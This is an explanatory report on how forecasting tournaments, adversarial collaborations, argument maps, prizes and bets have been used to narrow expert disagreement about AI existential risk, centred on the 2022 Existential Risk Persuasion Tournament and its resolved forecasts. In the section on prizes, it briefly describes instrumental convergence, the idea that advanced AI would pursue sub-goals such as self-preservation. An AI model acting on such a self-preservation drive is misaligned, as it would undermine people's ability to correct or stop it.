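# Tournaments, adversarial collaborations, argument maps and prizes as ways to settle expert disagreement on AI risk

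## The disagreement, and the tools tried on it

People who have studied artificial intelligence for years disagree to an unusual degree about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some put the probability for this century above one half, others below one in a thousand. Since 2021, researchers and funders have tried to narrow that gap, or at least explain it, with forecasting tournaments, moderated collaborations between opponents, argument maps, cash prizes, joint statements and bets. In this report, "the concerned" are those who give a high probability, and "the skeptics" are those who give a low one. The "ultimate question" is the long-run question they disagree on, usually whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

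### How wide the gap is

One of the largest surveys of expert opinion on AI risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that these answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered tightly around 10%. Their agreement does little to settle the question, because the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls.

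Public figures' estimates vary even more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks the event is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, and a looser definition leads to a higher probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could accept all of those figures. But definitions can't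 explain all of the disagreement, because the 1,321 researchers gave different answers after reading the same sentence.

### Putting a number on a single event

A weather forecaster can support a 30% forecast with records of many similar days, but there are no records of similar centuries to support a probability of existential catastrophe. That probability therefore has to be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects the event given what that person knows. One way to interpret it is as a bet, where someone whose degree of belief is 20% should regard $20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports. He may well be right about where the numbers come from, but they can still be useful, provided something rewards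 people for stating them honestly and getting them right.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty or a payment. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The most common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

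A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Reporting 5% to sound level-headed increases the expected penalty to 0.1825, and reporting 50% to raise the alarm increases it to 0.25. In general, a person who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Some rules that look sensible would instead reward people for hiding a worry. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting zero.

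All of this depends on resolution, when a question gets its official answer under rules written in advance. The main question, whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, resolves in that year, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

### Why ordinary debate has not shrunk it

The years before 2100 may not help much either. A concerned expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and spreads that risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026, puts the probability in any one year at about 0.3%. A skeptic puts it at practically zero. A year without a catastrophe is almost exactly what both predicted, so neither has much reason to change their estimate. Many concerned experts would instead concentrate the risk around the arrival of much more capable systems, in which case the years just after that arrival would be more informative. Even reaching 2100 without a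 catastrophe would not refute the 20% estimate, which implies an 80% chance of that outcome.

Nearer events could be more informative, but only if people say beforehand what they expect. Otherwise each side can read the same news as support. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". To remedy this, they ask a standing panel of 339 experts to make such forecasts every month.

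A little direct evidence on what a good public discussion does comes from an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent voice among those concerned about AI risk, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their probability estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their estimate and two lowered it. Ten self-described experts is a very small sample, the attendees had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the paper. Still, the pattern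 is what one would expect if debate mostly works by giving listeners arguments they have not heard, since experts have already heard them.

This stubbornness looks odd in light of a theorem proved by Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) states it, rational Bayesian agents must hold the same probability if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. A prior is the probability a person starts from before the evidence comes in, and a Bayesian is someone who revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The agents do not have to share their evidence. If you say 20% and a colleague you know to be rational says 1%, the colleague's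 number is evidence that they have seen something you have not, so you adjust. The colleague learns something from your adjustment in turn, and the process can stop only when the two numbers meet.

Real experts don't meet the condition about priors. One starts from the long record of predicted disasters that never came, and another from what has usually happened when a more capable group met a less capable one. They share no fact that would show which starting point is right. Common knowledge of everyone's honest probability is also hard to get, as Bostrom and colleagues note.

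Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned expert puts it at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Both see a piece of evidence and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each triples their odds, which moves the skeptic to about 0.3% and the concerned expert to about 43%. Both have updated correctly, but the ratio between their odds is unchanged, and they are further apart in percentage points than before.

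Very strong evidence would make the starting points almost irrelevant. If the evidence were ten thousand times as likely in one world as in the other, the skeptic would jump to about 91% and the concerned expert to nearly 100%. So one can try to find evidence that strong, to show that the two sides actually disagree about how strong the existing evidence is, or to get them to examine their starting points.

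### Five kinds of tool, and the cause each assumes

A **forecasting tournament** puts the same written questions to many people, collects their probabilities and reasons, and rewards accuracy. Its organizers assume that much of the disagreement comes from vague claims and bad incentives, because experts get attention for striking claims and nobody tracks their accuracy. Fixed wording and a scoring rule should remove that part of the disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. When questions resolve too late to pay forecasters for accuracy, organizers can use reciprocal scoring, which pays them for how well they predict a skilled group's forecasts. This keeps forecasters careful, but it rewards them for matching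 the group even if the group is wrong.

In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change each side's view. It suits disagreements that come from misunderstanding or from different expectations about the next few years. The participants look for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's probability on the ultimate question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the main attempt in this field, an eight-week project in 2023 between a skeptical group, with a median probability of 0.12%, and a concerned group, with a median of 20%.

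Different expectations about the speed of AI progress to 2030 seem to explain only part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that an expert panel made in May and June 2026 of the probability that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If everyone shared those two numbers, someone certain of slow progress and someone certain of rapid progress would differ by a factor of five. The medians in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 160, though the comparison is loose because the two projects defined catastrophe differently. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel also wrote that they expected smaller disasters to come first and trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity,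 which may explain another part of the gap.

An **argument map** is a diagram that breaks a conclusion into claims and shows which claims support or undercut which. People who build one suspect that the two sides have lost track of where they disagree, and may also suspect that they disagree in more than one place. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in sequence. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, given the steps before it, arrives at a total of 59%. Someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 3%. Neither gives an extreme estimate for any one step, but the totals differ almost twentyfold. A map can show how the differences at each step produce that gap, which a debate over the totals cannot do.

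A **prize** pays for the argument or evidence that does most to change a reader's mind, often the funder's. Offering one assumes that good arguments are missing and that nobody has had a reason to write them down. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some support for the first assumption. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to the case for concern, that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and low concern may explain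 the unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so any missing arguments are missing on both sides.

A **wager** between named opponents addresses the suspicion that they don't mean what they say. If one person believes an event has a 20% chance and another believes it has a 60% chance, both should be glad to trade, at any price between $20 and $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Refusing to trade suggests that at least one of them doesn't quite mean the number, though a dislike of gambling could also explain it. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so it makes sense to bet on nearer events, which means that betting, too, relies on differing near-term expectations. A joint statement serves a similar purpose without money,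 since opponents put their names to what they both accept and where they still differ.

### Adversarial collaboration outside AI

Of the five, adversarial collaboration has the longest record of use in scientific disputes, nearly all of it in psychology and economics. According to Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term for projects meant to end disputes that persist because researchers run studies supporting their own view and neglect the rest. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes four steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Kahneman used the method himself in a 1998 paper with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec on what people regret, subtitled "A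 debate and partial resolution".

Partial resolution is typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. Asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, ten (34%) reported a change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers could only code as complicated. The complicated answers often described each side's effect as holding under different conditions. One arbiter, a neutral third party who had overseen several projects, said they had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, and added that the results had not warranted it.

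Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had worked on a project that was published or close to it, and nobody who had abandoned one answered. Participants reported their changes of belief from memory, with no measurements before and after, and their recollections tended to favor their own side. None said that the results had favored the other side more than their own, while five complained that their adversary had changed their views too little. On the other hand, most reported little or no personal conflict, nobody rated the joint work below their usual standard, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those only under the right circumstances.

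Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported a better outcome in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. People shown an array of faces overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it further when that group is also a minority in their own community. A language model sorted the competing claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined into two and registered in advance. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities independently to separate the two influences. Participants overestimated more when the group was also a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the data. The study had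 no comparison group working without the language model, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying forecasters, is an author of this study, of the survey of past adversaries and of the expert panel on AI, so much of the evidence on these methods comes from people who also promote them.

That dispute had nearly everything the AI dispute lacks. It concerned a single quantity, a percentage that anyone could compare with the true one, and the camps made opposite predictions about it. Researchers could vary the suspected cause in an experiment that took months rather than decades, and both sides accepted the design before they saw a result. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the camps had found evidence strong enough to outweigh their starting points. No one can run such an experiment on superhuman AI, because it would require assigning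 some worlds to build it and others not to. A collaboration on AI risk can at best find a nearer-term question to stand in for the experiment, and both sides then have to agree on how much its answer would tell them.

### Four outcomes to judge by

Whether an attempt worked depends on what one wanted from it, and four outcomes are worth keeping apart.

The simplest measure of whether a tool worked is whether participants' probabilities on the ultimate question changed and moved closer together. Percentage points alone can mislead. A skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled their estimate, while a concerned expert who goes from 20% to 19% has reduced theirs by only a twentieth, though the second change is ten times larger in points. Convergence doesn't prove accuracy either, because people also change their estimates when they are tired, outnumbered or want to be agreeable.

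Two sides can come to understand each other better without changing their probability estimates. A good test is whether each side can state the other's position in terms the other would endorse. Many of the participants who told Isch and colleagues that their change of mind was complicated seem to have gained this kind of understanding, and a study that measured only shifts in probability would have missed it.

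An attempt may also find checkable questions, which are cruxes that resolve in a few years and on which the two sides expect different answers. These are useful even if nobody changes their mind at the time, because both sides commit in advance to what later events will mean. Their value depends on someone later checking how the questions resolved.

The last consideration is the effect on decisions. A funder or government does not need experts to agree on a number if the same grant or regulation makes sense at 2% and at 20%. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the attendees in Kestin and Soares' sample already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% of them put that risk below 40%. A shift in estimates that a forecaster would consider small can also change whether a grant is approved.

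## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first large test of whether paid, structured argument could bring concerned experts and skeptical forecasters closer to agreement. Philip Tetlock's research team, now part of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran it online from June to October 2022. The team asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, disease, nuclear weapons and other sources, had them debate their forecasts in groups, and tracked how much the forecasts changed.

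### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts reverse the two numbers, but only this order fits the dropout figures. The AI model Claude compared the tournament paper's 2023 and 2025 versions in *Deep Analysis*, written for The Unjournal, a group that commissions public reviews of research. *Deep Analysis* quotes the 2025 version as reporting that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. That means 19% of the 89 superforecasters and 51% of the 80 experts dropped out, which matches the rates that readers discussed when the results appeared.

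The superforecasters had earned that title mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics. To find experts, the organizers advertised, received more than 500 expressions of interest and picked the applicants they judged best qualified. Two analysts classified people by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Experts counted as domain experts only on the risks they worked on, so a specialist in nuclear policy was not a domain expert on AI. Everyone was supposed to answer the question on extinction from AI, and 27 domain experts, 44 other experts and 88 superforecasters did. The "AI experts" in the results below are therefore about 27 people.

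The tournament's AI experts were not a random sample of AI researchers, and the organizers warned that the people who signed up did not represent their fields. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems.

### From private forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates between 2024 and 2100. The organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and to write a rationale for each forecast.

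In the first stage participants worked alone, which gave the organizers a record of each person's beliefs before anyone tried to persuade them. In the second they joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, where they could read each other's forecasts, comment and revise. The organizers merged these into mixed teams for the third stage, when the two groups argued with each other for the first time. Toward the end the teams summarized their arguments in shared documents, and in the fourth stage participants read another team's summary before making their final forecasts. Most of the discussion took place in comment threads, where people replied when they had time.

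Participants could earn money for staying to the end, for accuracy and for persuasion. The organizers used an ordinary proper scoring rule for questions that resolve by 2030. They also offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Requiring both presumably kept persuasive writers with poor judgment from earning the bonus.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

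For questions about 2050 and 2100, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021).

Suppose two groups with no contact each forecast the chance of some catastrophe by 2100. Each member of group A will receive $100, minus $5,000 times the squared gap between their forecast and group B's median. If that median is 4%, a forecaster who wrote 6% loses 5,000 × 0.02² = $2 and keeps $98, while one who wrote 15% loses 5,000 × 0.11² = $60.50 and keeps $39.50. The organizers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in. They need to keep the groups apart because people who can talk to each other can agree on an answer. For this reason, the XPT compared each forecaster with participants outside that person's own discussions.

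The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Mantic Monday 11/15* why this could produce accurate forecasts even though the formula doesn't include the true answer. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural Schelling point, the answer people converge on when they have to coordinate without communicating. The same logic extends to questions that will never resolve, such as what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

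Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group scored by neither method. This is good evidence that people can be paid for predicting each other without losing accuracy, at least where everyone can look up similar facts. It is weaker evidence for questions about AI in 2100, where forecasters may predict each other's answers more from reputation and habit than from shared facts.

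One objection is that the rule rewards guessing the consensus. In the example above, a forecaster who has excellent private reasons for believing 20% but expects group B to say 4% earns the most by writing 4%, and would lose the whole $100 by writing 20%. If everyone expected everyone else to write 50%, then writing 50% would pay the most. One superforecaster who took part in the XPT thought that the rule discouraged people from using evidence that was hard to put into words or verify, and that it invited groupthink. The same participant thought the incentives might have been too weak to matter. The outcome suggests they were too weak, because a strong financial incentive to match the consensus should have brought the forecasts closer together over four months, but they stayed far apart.

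The penalty also works poorly for small probabilities because it is based on squared distance. If group B's median were 0.4%, a forecaster who wrote 3% would lose only $3.38 of the $100, despite giving a probability more than seven times the median. The gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters was almost exactly this size. A rule based on ratios would penalize that gap more, but it would also heavily penalize small errors near zero.

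### What the two groups forecast

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians for all causes combined come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and the tournament's full write-up breaks them down by cause. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, later gave the institute $75,000 for the write-up.

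| Event by 2100 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | about 2% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The institute summarized the result in percentage points, and by that measure experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about anything else. But the gap was similar for AI and nuclear risk when measured as a ratio. AI experts gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and for nuclear experts on nuclear extinction the ratio was about seven. The disagreement about AI extinction may therefore have little to do with AI itself.

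Individual answers support the same conclusion. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general sense of how fragile civilization is could explain this, as could a general view about how much weight to give vivid but unprecedented scenarios. Detailed arguments about machine learning can't explain why someone is unusually worried about nuclear war. Participants seem to have brought different starting points to the whole subject of human extinction. However, selection could produce the same pattern, because people who worry about one such risk often join communities that discuss all of them.

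The experts' median probability for extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. These ratios only roughly estimate how likely each group thought extinction was if a catastrophe happened, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would ever kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

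In a survey that the researchers ran alongside the tournament, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, which is a reason to be careful with all of these small numbers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that the size of the effect surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts, who had already thought about the topic, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but as one reader replied, an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous. The tournament's participants answered in percentages, and some of the difference between 3% and 0.38% could reflect what each group thinks a small percentage sounds like.

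The researchers' published confidence intervals show how precisely the sample estimates each group's median forecast, not how unsure each member was.

### Four months of argument and little movement

The third stage was supposed to bring the groups' views closer together, but it mostly failed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

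Over the persuasion stages, the domain experts' median estimate of AI risk fell somewhat, toward the superforecasters' median, while the superforecasters became more skeptical and moved away from the experts. Specialists in existential risk as a whole showed no clear pattern. Whether this amounts to convergence depends on the measure. If, to use invented numbers, one group went from 4% to 3% and the other from 0.6% to 0.3%, the gap would shrink from 3.4 to 2.7 percentage points, but the first group's estimate would go from about seven times the second's to ten times. It is also hard to call this mutual persuasion, since nothing the experts wrote made the typical superforecaster more concerned.

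Some individuals did change their minds. One expert recalled convincing "quite a few people" to raise their estimates by offering considerations they had not thought of and by clearing up misreadings of the questions. A superforecaster raised a forecast for extinction from non-anthropogenic risks, meaning those that humans do not cause, from 0.01% to 2% after learning that an alien invasion would count as one.

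Forecasts on nearer and more concrete questions sometimes moved much further. The domain experts' median forecast for the cost of the computing power used in the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament. This is weak evidence that people are easier to persuade when a question has a checkable answer, because hardly any domain experts answered the optional technical questions. A companion question, on the amount of computing used, drew 33 superforecasters, five other experts and two domain experts. In groups that small, one person correcting a mistake can shift the median by a factor of 50.

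### Tired teams and too few AI specialists

Participants' accounts suggest that much of the expected debate never took place. Damien Laird, a participant, remembered many conversations in which both sides had learned something and updated, but doubted that any had happened in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Throughout the tournament, Laird wanted to set up calls to examine assumptions. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered their reasoning well and had only their notes. They described their team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and thought a group of three to five would have been more engaging.

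The discussion was also spread thinly. A superforecaster on another team felt that returns had diminished drastically after a couple of weeks, with more than two months left, and that exchanging summaries at the end added almost nothing. This participant would rather have spent the time on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human-level to far beyond it, but the organizers encouraged people to spread their attention over more than the 15 questions they were assigned. New comments were also hard to find because people had to look through many separate pages on the website. Another participant thought that most of the best discussions came late, but that participant's team may have had more people left.

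Some of the participants who stayed made little effort. One participant complained of forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

Low engagement surely explains part of the result, but probably not most of it. If it were the main cause, the most active participants should have changed their forecasts noticeably more than the rest, but they also mostly kept theirs. The institute's follow-up study in 2023 gave a smaller group far more time to argue, and its two camps still ended far apart.

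Another complaint is that the skeptics never heard the strongest case for concern, because the people best able to make it were not there. The superforecaster who disliked the long persuasion stages had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and came away with the impression of knowing as much about AI risk as any of the experts on the team. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and this participant could not get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. Having spent years among people who took AI progress for granted, the participant admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI was underrated in 2022. The one success was with a skeptic who thought it a mystery how a computer could understand causality, and who became more open after reading the computer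 scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject.

This account fits Field's later finding that the least concerned experts are also the least familiar with the main arguments. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, when a forecaster could dismiss AI progress without having used AI much. The skeptics also had the advantage of numbers. Superforecasters usually supplied more than 55% of the answers to a question, and by the end they outnumbered the experts by almost two to one, so a domain expert arguing for a high probability was often alone in the thread. But a lack of experts can't explain why the experts kept their estimates several times higher than everyone else's. They had heard the arguments of many skeptics, and most remained unconvinced.

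### Did people look for evidence that suited them?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the paper, the organizers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents methodically sifting through clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were people with limited rationality who searched for confirming evidence "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". The prospect of soon looking foolish discourages people from ignoring inconvenient facts about next year's election, but they will never face that embarrassment over a forecast for 2100.

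As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding fits a more charitable explanation equally well. An expert might think that AI becomes dangerous only once it can do nearly all human work, and expect this to happen around 2045. That expert's forecasts for 2024 and 2030 would look like everyone else's, and the forecast for 2100 would look extreme, without any bias. The tournament's data suggest that many participants held a view of this kind. The most and least concerned forecasters agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they seem to have had similar expectations for the next few years but different theories about what comes afterward.

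The second finding is better evidence because the other participants' forecasts were recorded and could be checked. The concerned participants predicted those forecasts wrongly, and under reciprocal scoring they could lose money for it. Someone who looks mainly for supporting arguments would come to think the case was obvious, and would expect others to think so too.

But people can also make this mistake innocently. Those who know little about a crowd can reasonably treat their own opinion as a small sample of what thoughtful people believe, which pulls their guesses toward their own view. A concerned expert whose colleagues are also concerned will have an unrepresentative sample of other people's opinions too. An overestimate made before the discussions shows only that someone had not met many skeptics, but the same overestimate would be much harder to excuse after three months of reading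 skeptical teammates' forecasts.

The same tendency may explain another result that people sometimes cite in favor of the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If people who predict others well also tend to have good judgment, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers, and there is evidence that scores for predicting others' views correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But if everyone's guesses about others lean toward their own opinion, and most participants give low probabilities, then those who give low probabilities will predict the group better without having better judgment.

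Both pieces of evidence also concern only one camp, which is a weakness. The skeptics did not change their views either, so a habit of seeking confirmation ought to show up among them as well. One could check whether the skeptics underestimated the concerned participants' forecasts by a similar factor. The superforecasters who dismissed AI progress as hype and would not look more closely sound very much like people protecting a belief. The concerned participants were not worse forecasters in general, either. On the questions that had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-run risk.

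Different starting points can keep even rational people from agreeing, so the stalemate may not need a special explanation. But that does not explain why neither group took the other's disagreement as a sign that it had missed something. Superforecasters saw the experts on extinction as people who had chosen the subject because it frightened them, while the experts saw superforecasters as generalists with a good record on elections and wars but no particular knowledge of AI. Either view could be correct, and either allows a person to listen to an opponent for months without changing their mind.

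### Reviewers' criticisms, and a redesign

The Unjournal commissioned two anonymous reviews of the 2023 paper, the first dated July 2024, along with a summary by David Reinstein and Anca Hanea. *Deep Analysis* reports that the reviewers criticized the lack of training for participants and the statistics. They thought that the confidence intervals failed to capture the uncertainty properly, that the method of combining forecasts was inappropriate, and that the researchers should have estimated how answers depended on one another. They also raised questions about the choice of experts, the effect of the dropouts, and whether showing participants "Prior Forecasts" had anchored them, keeping their answers close to those numbers.

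The point about training looks right, since many participants seem to have submitted impossible combinations of forecasts. Even a short exercise on coherent probabilities would have caught these errors. Dropout is a more serious problem for studying persuasion. Half of the experts left, and those willing to keep arguing for four months may well hold their views more firmly than those who quit. If so, the tournament's results understate how far a typical expert would move. The researchers kept the forecasts of people who left in the relevant analyses, which partly protects the medians, but nobody can measure how the fourth month of discussion would have affected someone who quit in the second.

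The 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, adds a discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and a coordinator passes their arguments between them, so nobody has to defend a position in public or defer to a famous name. The XPT borrowed its private first round from Delphi, but then allowed participants to be identified and gave them earlier access to each other's forecasts. The researchers concede that this "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily when nobody is watching and they haven't publicly committed to a position. They suggest keeping judgments anonymous through all four stages next time.

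Several participants wanted nearly the opposite. They asked for calls, smaller teams and some connection with the people they were arguing with, and to at least one of them, teammates already felt like anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both camps more stubborn, which hiding individual names would not necessarily fix. Anonymity would help if embarrassment stops people from updating, while calls and smaller teams would help if people don't update because they lack the patient back-and-forth needed to discover what they disagree about. Everyone in the XPT used the same format, so its results can't show which problem mattered more. An organizer could find out by randomly assigning some teams to anonymous written rounds and others to small groups that talk.

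## How the 2022 forecasts fared, and what has moved experts since

Neither camp had persuaded the other when the tournament ended in October 2022, but some of its questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives scores for the first 38 to resolve, out of 172. (The institute presumably counts each date on a question separately.) The 38 questions covered AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

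### Too slow on AI, too fast on green technology

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
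| QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Domain experts therefore expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, but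 were closer to the truth only on AI. Their greater accuracy there may partly reflect a tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field.

Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were similarly accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could explain a gap that small. Members of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence for the trend algorithm.

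The groups tied even though experts gave the AI results two and a half times as much probability, partly because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with those four tests. Common scoring rules also give little credit for being slightly less wrong. Under the Brier score, where the worst possible penalty is 1, a forecast of 8.6% for olympiad gold receives a penalty of 0.835 and a forecast of 2.3% receives 0.955. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

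### Do the AI misses discredit the skeptics?

These results give people worried about AI some evidence against the superforecasters who had dismissed recent progress as hype. Suppose the experts' forecasts came from one theory of AI progress and the superforecasters' from another. Each result then favors the experts' theory by the ratio in the table. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, but they are not, because the same general improvement in language models produced all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only about 2.5. The right figure is between those two, probably nearer the low end.

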